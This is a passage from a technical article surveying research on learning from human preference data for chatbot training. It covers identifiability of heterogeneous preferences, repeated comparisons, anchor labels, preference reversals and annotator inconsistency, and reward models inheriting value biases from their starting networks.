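Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. The weights differ between people, and the target is the distribution of these weights across the population. In a simple example with humour as the only feature, the sentimental toast scores −1, the funny one scores 1, and a third toast that mixes both styles scores 0.

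If half the people put a weight of 1 on humour and the other half put a weight of −1, their choices cancel and the vote on every pair of toasts splits evenly. The votes also split evenly if the weights are 3 and −3, or if nobody cares about humour. But these three populations differ in how often people pick the mixed toast when choosing among all three.

| Weights on humour | Any two toasts | Choose the mixed toast out of three |
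|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 50–50 | 33.3% |
| 1 for half, −1 for half | 50–50 | 24.5% |
| 3 for half, −3 for half | 50–50 | 4.7% |

When people feel strongly either way, the mixed toast is rarely anyone's favourite. Pairwise votes don't show this, even if the opposed groups are only part of a larger population, because the votes of two equal-sized groups with exactly opposite weights always cancel out.

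Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem that the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. It shows that one choice per person from three or more options identifies the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited people. People need only name their favourite, without ranking the rest. The theorem has three further conditions:

- Extreme weights must be rare enough for the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments to determine it. Most familiar distributions, including the normal, satisfy this.
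- The features of all the options must vary freely over a range that includes zero. A dataset with only a few kinds of response would not be enough.
- People's weights must be unrelated to the prompts and responses they see. This probably fails when users write their own prompts, because people with different tastes may ask about different things.

The theorem also assumes a particular choice rule, including its noise level, so having people choose among three responses does not provide the common unit needed to compare their utilities.

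Another approach is to collect many varied pairwise choices from the same person. If we knew the probability of each choice, its log odds would give one equation for the weights the person places on different features, and enough different equations would determine all the weights. But the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has very many features.

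### Testing three-way choices

To test the theory, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users of three personality types. The first two types had exactly opposite tastes and each made up 30% of the population, while the third made up 40%. Each user chose once from two or three phrases describing a personality. The researchers' method alternated between estimating each user's type and training a separate language model for each type.

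The table shows how often the model that suited each personality best agreed with that personality's choices.

| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate models, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Separate models, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

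Three-way choices helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts. But the models still did far worse than those trained with the true types and plentiful data, and the third personality did slightly worse. A choice from three phrases also contains more information than a choice from two, which could explain some of the gain. Identifiability guarantees success only with unlimited data and ideal fitting, and this experiment had neither.

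In a second experiment, simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 survey questions by choosing between two options. Separate models favoured the chosen answers by wider margins than a single model did, but their average accuracy was almost the same (73.5% against 73.0%).

### When pairwise votes can be enough

Pairwise votes can identify a divided population if researchers know enough about its structure. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider a population with exactly two types of people, each following the Bradley–Terry model with its own scores. They prove that with at least five options, unlimited anonymous votes on every pair identify the size of each group and both sets of scores, apart from the scores' zero points. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so scores and group sizes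 drawn at random would almost never be among them.

Four options are too few because they leave more unknowns than equations. With n options, each type has n − 1 free scores, and the size of the first group adds one more unknown. Each pair of options gives one equation, so there are seven unknowns but only six equations with four options, and nine unknowns and ten equations with five. Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, but Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to prove that there almost always is one. Four options are enough if each person chooses from three of them or ranks all four.

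This is consistent with the toasts, because two groups of equal size with exactly opposite tastes are one of the rare exceptions. A population close to an exception is technically identifiable, but identifying it could require an enormous number of votes. The result also depends on having exactly two types. Shirali and colleagues' impossibility result allows any number of types, and anonymous votes don't guarantee that there are only two.

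Some existing datasets contain more information than engineers use. For example, the pairs within each InstructGPT contractor's ranking are known to reflect one person's choices, which provides evidence about different types of people. Fitting one score to those pairs discards that evidence.

### How many repeats are needed to recover average utility

A company could also keep using pairwise comparisons but ask each person about the same pair more than once. Two answers per person identify the mean and variance of people's choice probabilities. Those two numbers aren't enough to determine average utility, which depends on the average log odds.

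Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many more comparisons are needed. They consider users who compare chatbots on various tasks. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 and can otherwise vary freely across users and tasks. Every user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same known sensitivity β. The aim is to rank the chatbots by average utility, and the difficulty depends on Δ, the smallest gap between any two averages.

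An obvious method is to estimate each person's utility difference from their repeated answers, limit each estimate to between −1 and 1, and average the estimates. But if a person's true difference is 1, their estimate can be too low but never too high. Recruiting more people does not remove this bias, so the number of repeats per person and task has to grow at least as fast as 1/Δ².

A better method uses the fact that, if p is the chance that a person picks A, the log odds equal

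(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

Here p² is the chance that A wins twice in a row, p³ is the chance that it wins three times in a row, and so on. With d repeats, researchers can therefore estimate the first d terms without bias. If p is 73.1%, the log odds are 1. The first term is 0.46, the first five add up to 0.93 and the first ten add up to 0.99.

Someone who picks A five times out of five would ordinarily get an infinite estimate. Aiyer and Shao replace it with (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/β, or about 2.28/β, which makes the average over many people very nearly right.

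Because the missing terms shrink exponentially, the number of repeats only has to grow with the logarithm of 1/Δ. With β equal to 1, the bound in the proof is 12 repeats for a gap of 0.1, 18 for a gap of 0.01 and 24 for a gap of 0.001. When people are more consistent, with β equal to 5, the bound for a gap of 0.1 rises to nearly 380 repeats, because someone who almost always picks A reveals little about how much they prefer it. The number of people and tasks still has to grow roughly as 1/Δ².

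No method can improve on logarithmic growth. With d repeats, the probability of any set of answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so even with unlimited people, the answers determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p to the power d. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that agree on all of these averages but have opposite rankings by average utility.

This limit applies to the largest number of repeats anyone must provide. Aiyer and Shao also give a method that draws the number of repeats at random for each person and task. The number is usually small, and the method gives more weight to the rare long sequences. The average number of repeats stays constant as the gap shrinks, and it was between 1 and 2.24 in one set of simulations.

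They also tested the methods on simulated users based on votes from Chatbot Arena. They sorted prompts into 30 groups, estimated chatbots' scores in each group, and selected five chatbots with a smallest average gap of 0.005. They then gradually changed the mix of prompts to make the task harder for the obvious method, while keeping every chatbot's average utility the same. As the mix changed, the obvious method needed far more repeats, but the others were hardly affected. These tests used real differences between prompts but did not include differences between people who asked similar questions.

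Existing data fall well short of these requirements. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, which is fewer than three votes each on average, and those may not have been repeats of one comparison on one task. Collecting repeats would also make it harder to assume that the votes are independent. A person asked the same question twice might not remember their first answer, but a person asked 12 times probably would remember earlier answers. Using fresh responses from the same two chatbots would make memory less of a problem, but differences between those responses would add to the noise.

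### Two fixed standards

People can also judge each response against a fixed standard instead of another response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that the utility of a response follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The chance that A beats B is then

Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. As with Bradley–Terry scores and an unknown sensitivity, comparisons leave the zero point and the unit undetermined. Two responses with equal means also split the vote evenly however large their spreads are.

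Two standards, or anchors, remove the ambiguity. Suppose 0 means "good enough to use" and 1 means "excellent". If 84.1% of people think the funny toast is good enough and 50% think it excellent, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures for the sentimental toast are 69.1% and 50%, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. In general, if a share q₁ of people put a response above the lower standard t₁ and a share q₂ put it above the higher standard t₂,

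s = (t₂ − t₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)) and r = t₁ + s × Φ⁻¹(q₁).

The mean r is the average utility that anonymous comparisons could not reveal. The anchors provide it if we assume a common scale, on which "excellent" requires the same utility for everyone. If one group uses the word more generously, the method will count that as stronger liking. The standard deviation also combines differences between people with changes in each person's mood, so the company would still have to ask the same people twice to separate division from noise.

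Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with split votes. They had no human anchor labels, so they made them from the scores of another reward model or of AI judges. Their method usually improved predictions. With one small language model trained on the MultiPref dataset, accuracy on the RewardBench test was 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model, 73.2% for the normal model without anchors, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors. On a second test, PPE-P, the Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3%, higher than the 56.3% with anchors from the other reward model.

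The gains may come partly from copying a stronger model's judgement, which would help even if the variances were meaningless. The labels recorded whether a machine's score passed a threshold, not what share of people thought a response was good enough. Researchers would need anchor labels from people to learn how much those people disagree about a response.

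## Answers that change with the question and the occasion

A company can learn more about what people want from repeated questions, abstain buttons and fixed standards, provided that people want the same thing however it asks. Psychologists have known for more than fifty years that what people want often depends on how they are asked.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

One bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs like this and asked which bet they would rather play. About an hour later, they showed the students each bet alone and asked for the lowest price they would sell it for.

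If each bet has a single value to a student, the bet they choose should also get the higher price. For six pairs of bets, the answers came out like this:

| | Higher price for the safer bet | Higher price for the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safer bet 51.0% of the time but priced it higher only 11.6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

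Careless answers can't explain this. Suppose that a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and that choosing and pricing each have their own error rate. The four percentages in the table then imply that p(1 − p) is about 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. The students also said they felt as strongly about the choices that their prices contradicted as about the others.

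Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win, then adjusting downwards by too little. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. The students priced the riskier bets an average of $3.56 above what they were worth, but priced the safer bets about right. Results can also differ between two ways of asking for a price. When the researchers asked a second group for the most they would pay for a bet, instead of the least they would sell it for, the main kind of reversal fell to 27.1% of pairs and the opposite kind rose to 12.7%.

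A third group of 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel and had two chances to reconsider each answer. Eleven of them still made the predicted reversal at least some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

Reversals like these can cost money. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with one student who had chosen the safer bet all three times but settled on prices of 550 points for the riskier bet and 400 for the safer one. A trader could sell him the riskier bet for 550, let him swap it for the safer bet he prefers, and then buy the safer bet back for 400. The trader would then have both bets and 150 of the student's points, and could start again. The researchers interviewed 11 students who had made reversals. Six changed an answer after a little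 persuasion, three changed only after hearing about this trade, and two refused to change anything.

### Preferences that form during the question

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on two older ideas to argue that the same problem affects the preference data used to train chatbots.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when surveys put the same political questions to the same people at different times, the correlation between their answers was quite low on several issues. Many people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

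The other comes from Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. They care about things such as safety or a large prize but have no fixed rule for weighing them, so their answer depends on which one the question brings to mind.

An abstain button should screen out many non-attitudes. It is less likely to screen out constructed preferences, because someone who has just formed a preference has one to report.

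### What a third option can do

One of the students in the roulette experiment explained that his valuation of a bet changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". A choice between two things can also depend on what else is on offer, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that behavioural research has found such effects even from irrelevant alternatives.

Suppose people are evenly split between a short answer without sources and a long answer with six sources. A company then adds a third answer, equally long but with only two sources. Hardly anyone picks it, but it makes the six sources look impressive, and the share choosing the six-source answer rises from 50% to 60%.

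No model in which each answer has its own value can produce this rise, even if the values differ between people and change at random from one occasion to the next. Anyone who values the long answer most of the three also values it more than the short one, so adding a third option can reduce the long answer's votes but can't increase them.

Chidambaram and colleagues use three-way choices to detect opposed tastes, taking the share of people who pick the middle option as evidence of how strongly people feel. If the middle option also changes how the other two look, their method will wrongly attribute that change to people's tastes.

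### When annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers paired similar prompts scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

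The PRISM figure overstates how often people changed their minds. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the chatbot's responses were identical in only 65. In the rest, the person may have thought one response was better. When the researchers also required both responses to come from the same chatbot, 44 pairs were left, with an average difference of 35 points. They sorted these pairs into four types.

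| Type of answer | What it means | Example, with the scores one person gave | Pairs | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
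| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the response or the task | A reply that only repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, which may not be settled yet | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it and allow for differences between people |

The four types are useful, but the counts are weak evidence. The researchers assigned the types by judgement, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 pairs involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have been comparing it each time with other responses they had just seen. Because the 44 pairs include only inconsistent scores, they can't show how common non-attitudes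 are in PRISM as a whole.

PRISM also can't show whether people disagree with each other more than with themselves, which researchers need to know to separate noise from lasting division. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people score the same item.

A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is cleaner because it repeated the same comparisons. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged 75 of the pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". This difference is in the expected direction, but with so few answers it could be due to chance. In some of the remaining 32% of cases,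 people said the second time that the answers were about the same, rather than switching to the other answer.

### When a change of wording changes the average

Contradictory answers have little effect on an average if they cancel out. Three of the prompt pairs in PluriHarms show when this happens. Ghafouri and colleagues considered the two prompts in each pair equivalent, so any gap between their scores should come from the wording.

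| Subject of the prompts | People whose scores differed by more than 30 | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Large changes were about equally common for the app and the reactor. For the app, they went in both directions and the average barely moved, so a model trained on many people's scores would learn much the same thing from either wording. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, and recruiting more people would only make the estimate of that drop more precise.

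The two reactor prompts may not be equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms". The other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which some people may have taken for an engineering question. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and there were only three pairs.

### Whether inconsistent annotators tilt the verdict

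Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. These figures use a measure of inconsistency that doesn't involve repeated or reworded prompts.

The researchers had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they calculated the variance of the annotator's scores within the theme and divided it by the variance of the same number of scores drawn at random from all of that person's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the person scored prompts on the same theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference. Most people's average ratio was below 1, so their scores were at least somewhat structured by theme.

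The less consistent annotators tended to give lower harm scores. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and average harm score was −0.65, and the more consistent half of the annotators gave scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If the halves contribute equally, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half the gap between them.

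The 18.6% may combine two separate comparisons. In an appendix, the researchers draw groups of five annotators and take the majority view on whether each prompt scores above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the majority changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If there were about 150 prompts, these 28 changes would be close to 18.6%, and removing the less consistent half would have changed only about 11% of verdicts. The researchers don't report how many verdicts would change if they removed half the annotators at random.

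A high ratio may not be a fault, either. Suppose one person scores every prompt about privacy at 90, while another gives 20 to mild requests and 90 to serious ones. The second person has a higher variance within the theme and a lower average, but may be making careful distinctions that they would repeat exactly if asked again. Removing such people would make the data stricter but no more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting annotators in this way improves the reward model.

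They found no easy way to pick out inconsistent annotators in advance. Age, education, politics, psychological traits and several other characteristics explained almost none of the variation. Repeating some questions would be more direct. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-item task that costs $5,000 would add only $250.

### A consistent answer to a different question

Repeating a question won't reveal every problem, because annotators can each answer consistently while interpreting the question differently, like the people who pictured different weddings when they judged the toasts. Suppose annotators are told to choose the more helpful response to a user who has just lost her job. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and always pick a list of steps for claiming benefits, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive and always picks a sympathetic reply.

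To find out whether this has happened, a company could ask annotators how they understood the word, or have them rate information and support separately. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend differential item functioning, a method from educational testing for finding questions that work differently in different groups. If two groups score most responses alike but consistently disagree on those that are sympathetic but uninformative, they may be defining the word differently.

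### Ratings against comparisons

In chatbot training, comparing two responses and rating each one alone are the closest equivalents to choosing and pricing. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on 500 pairs of responses. Some workers rated each response from 1 to 7, and others picked the better response in a pair or called the two equal. They combined several people's judgements in each format, then checked whether the ratings and the comparisons gave the same result. They did the same with GPT-3.5 as the judge on 42,000 pairs.

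| Result from the two formats | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs when people judged them and 58% when GPT-3.5 did. In most of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. But when people's judgements produced a winner in both formats, the winners differed about a third of the time.

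This is weaker evidence than the experiment with bets, because different people supplied the ratings and the comparisons. Ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of the mismatch. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. The agreement was 62.7%. Under the same scoring, the agreement between ratings and comparisons in the table is 63.1%. So people who used different formats agreed about as well as people who used the same one. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a majority is less noisy than one person, so two majorities should agree more often. The format may still have some effect, but this experiment can't show how large it is.

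The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained system won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained system 39.2%. When people rated responses individually, the rating-trained system was slightly ahead. A company that tests its reward model in the same format it used for training may therefore overestimate how much the model has improved its chatbot.

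More recent work doesn't clearly favor either format. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging aesthetics agreed with each other more when they made comparisons than when they gave ratings. The formats can also largely agree: *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85, on one dataset, between experts' direct scores and scores fitted to people's comparisons. With AI judges, comparisons can be less robust than absolute scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding superficial features that the judge favored flipped about 35% of its comparisons but only 9% of its absolute scores.

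### The cost of unknown thresholds

People also use rating scales differently, so a 4 from a strict annotator may reflect a higher opinion than a 5 from a generous one. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at the two ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%.

Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, examine how hard it is to rank items from thumbs-up ratings in a simple case. Everyone agrees on how good each item is, and nobody makes mistakes, but each person gives a thumbs up only to items above their own threshold. If two films have quality 0.60 and 0.62, a person with a threshold of 0.50 likes both and a person with a threshold of 0.80 likes neither. Only someone whose threshold lies between 0.60 and 0.62 can show which film is better,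 and the researchers don't know in advance who that is.

With unlimited people, someone will eventually separate any two films of different quality, so the order is identifiable. But if qualities and thresholds are drawn at random, the expected number of people needed for a perfect ranking is infinite, because two films may be almost equally good. Even a nearly perfect ranking of n films takes a number of people proportional to n². For 100 films, the formula implies that 10,000 people would leave roughly one neighbouring pair in doubt, if thresholds follow the same distribution as quality. If people compared films directly, a few hundred well-chosen comparisons would give the complete order.

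Even then, the ratings reveal only the order of the films' quality. The share of people who like a film is the share whose thresholds lie below its quality. If 60% like one film and 80% like another, we can't tell from the thumbs alone whether the second is far better, or only slightly better with many people's thresholds in the narrow gap between the two.

Real judges make mistakes in comparisons and sometimes disagree about the order, so comparisons may have a smaller advantage in practice than in this model. Villemaud and colleagues also assume that each person's threshold stays the same. If people become stricter during a session, a person may rate the same film lower later on.

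### Raters under strain

A rater's condition could also affect comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for such effects. They focus mainly on distress among people who read disturbing material for long periods, but the same reasoning would apply to fatigue. They suggest that distressed raters may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and mark down those that turn quickly to practical advice.

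Suppose two responses would normally split the vote evenly. If 20% of the judgements come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting response, that response gets 53% of the votes. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes scores it 0.12 higher than the other. Training can magnify this small difference. If the starting model gives both responses equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1, the trained chatbot gives the comforting response 77% of the time.

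More raters would help if mood made each person's judgements vary independently around their usual judgement, but not if strain usually pushed people in the same direction. Shared working conditions could also make raters' judgements less independent, so that a large workforce provides less information than its size suggests. In one of the proposal's illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

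These numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters, and most of the evidence they cite about psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers. Their planned pilot would measure the emotional style of three versions of an existing language model. It could show that the style changes during training, but not that raters' moods caused the change. A direct test would need records of which rater judged which comparison and when, ideally with the same comparison placed early in some shifts and late in others.

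### Whether a varying answer is still a usable probability

One reply is that preference models never assumed people always give the same answer. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a learner can treat this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) makes a similar case about disagreement between people, and trains AI judges to predict the whole distribution of human judgements instead of a single correct label.

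The 75% depends on which contexts the researchers used. Suppose an annotator picks A 90% of the time when the form asks "Which answer is better?" and 40% of the time when it asks "Which answer would you rather receive?" If 70% of the forms use the first wording, she picks A 75% of the time overall. If only 30% do, she picks it 55% of the time, and if none do, she usually picks B. With unlimited data, each mix of forms would identify a precise but different probability, even though her dispositions stay the same.

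This need not matter if the data come from the same kind of situation in which people will use the result. For example, a company that wants to predict which of two answers users will click on can collect clicks from the same screen. It is also reasonable to treat the probability as a fact about the person if it barely changes across a wide range of sensible wordings and layouts. In a small test of this, the scores for the app prompts were stable, at least on average, but those for the reactor prompts were not.

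When the probability does change, researchers can randomise the order of the answers and the wording of the question, and define the target as the average over a stated set of contexts. That makes the target definite, but someone still has to choose the set, just as someone has to choose the pool of responses for a Borda count. Averaging over left and right positions is easy to defend, because hardly anyone thinks an answer is better when it appears on the left. It is harder to decide what to do with the students who preferred the safer bet 51% of the time when choosing and 12% of the time when pricing, because the average of about 31% describes neither task.

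Researchers could instead show people their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by. Nine of the 11 students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed at least one answer, which might mean they had a considered preference all along. But the interviewer became more insistent the longer they held out, so their new answers may have depended on the questioning too.

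## Two reward models trained on the same comparisons

The same set of comparisons can produce different reward models. To build a reward model, engineers usually start with a language model that has already been trained on a vast amount of text, called the starting network. They add a layer that outputs a score and train the result on people's comparisons. If the comparisons identified a unique target, reward models built on different starting networks should come to agree.

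### Scoring every possible one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten public reward models with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A few example scores reveal little about what a reward model favours, so the study scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer and sorted the tokens by score. Tokens are the words, pieces of words and symbols that language models read and write, and the vocabulary is the full list of them. It has about 128,000 entries for Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma 2.

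One developer trained two of these reward models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Across all ten models, the starting network explained about 27% of the variation in how much their token rankings differed.

The follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), used a psychologists' dictionary of words about agency and communion. Agency concerns a person's own goals ("freedom", "success", "ability") and communion concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The researchers tested ten public reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, on 54 versions of the prompt. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

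When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so the models' preference for certain words depended on the question. The difference was medium-sized. On average, the top ten words in the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. In the Llama-based models, communion words still outnumbered agency words, 3.7 to 2.3.

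The same difference exists before any reward training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probability Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave each word as an answer, and found the difference both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the raw versions trained only to predict text.

They also calculated the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. As in DPO, this is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities. This log ratio gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would write, so they multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" then ranked first and "Love" second from last, ahead only of a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap tended to grow with the size of the models.

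### The same comparisons from two starting points

The ten public models differed in size, data and training method as well as starting network. To isolate the effect of the starting network, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Both runs used the Bradley–Terry loss, the same learning rate, 16 comparisons per step and two passes through the data. They updated only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computing power.

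The models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset. Separate runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, which has about 850,000 in total and doesn't overlap with Skywork. A copy of each model was saved every 1,000 training steps, and the whole vocabulary was ranked again.

In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. The Gemma-based model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "decision". The comparisons therefore brought the two models closer together, but the gap never closed. The ranks then settled during the first pass through the data, while the models were still training on new comparisons.

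| Starting networks | Comparisons | Gap in agency and communion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrowed early, then stopped closing |
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Smaller with more data; about 100,000 needed to mitigate it |
| Qwen and either of the others | Up to 106,000 | Did not close |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by other researchers | Over 630,000, with a different objective | Still large |

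Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did. This preference did not weaken during the Skywork run, and may have grown.

The figure of 100,000 is a rough estimate for two small networks and one pair of values. Each run used a fixed random seed, so the results don't show how much the gap would vary with other seeds. The last row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the training objective for those models included a term that preserved the network's ability to generate text, which may have kept it close to its starting point. Christian and colleagues accept that separating this effect from the effect of the starting network would take further experiments.

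### What the starting network fills in

These datasets mostly compare full chatbot responses, and hardly any of the comparisons are about whether love is greater than freedom. The reward model has to extend what it learned from long responses to one-word answers, and how it does so depends on the starting network.

Suppose a network describes each response by a single number, and training finds the weight to put on it. Two networks give identical numbers to all the long responses in the data, and both learn a weight of 1. But one gives "love" a 1.5 and "freedom" a 0.5, while the other does the reverse. The first reward model predicts that people will choose "love" over "freedom" 73.1% of the time and the second predicts 26.9%, although both fit every comparison equally well. More comparisons of long responses would measure the weight more precisely without changing either prediction.

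The starting network therefore acts as a prior, because it determines the answer where the data do not. This prior is implicit, since nobody wrote it down and the engineers may have chosen the network only for its performance.

This problem differs from the missing zero point, which no comparison of responses to the same prompt could reveal. Two models that rank "love" and "freedom" in opposite orders predict different choices, and people's votes on that pair would show which model was closer. The training data lack this kind of comparison, but someone could collect it. In the terms used earlier, the data have poor connectivity for these words.

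The training method could also be responsible. If engineers let the network change very little, it may be unable to fit new votes even when it is trained on them. In the example, suppose 60% of people choose "love". Neither network can fit both that result and the long responses unless training also changes the numbers the network gives to the words.

| Explanation for the gap | With more comparisons of long responses | With many votes on one-word answers |
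|---|---|---|
| The data don't cover these answers | Closes slowly or stalls | Closes |
| The training method keeps the network near its start | Stalls | Persists until engineers change the method |
| No comparison could identify the difference | Persists | Persists, but both models predict the same choices |

The last explanation fails because the models rank the words differently and so predict different choices. The results for Llama and Gemma fit the first explanation well, and the models trained with the extra term may illustrate the second. Qwen's results fit either. A direct test would add votes on one-word answers to some prompts and check whether the gap also closes on other prompts, but none of these experiments included such votes.

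The starting network influences how reward models judge longer answers as well as one-word ones. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models rank full responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked the responses of their own starting network, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. This was true even among reward models with the same training data.

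A chatbot can also pick up the lean twice, once from the network it is built from and once from its reward model. Suppose a company builds its chatbot and its reward model from a network that answers "freedom" twice as often as "love". If the reward model scores "freedom" 0.5 higher than "love" and the penalty weight is 1, the trained chatbot will say "freedom" 3.3 times as often as "love". The company could take its reward model from another family, but Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked much worse when the reward model and the chatbot had different starting points, even when both descended from the same Llama model.

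### Equal accuracy, different reward models

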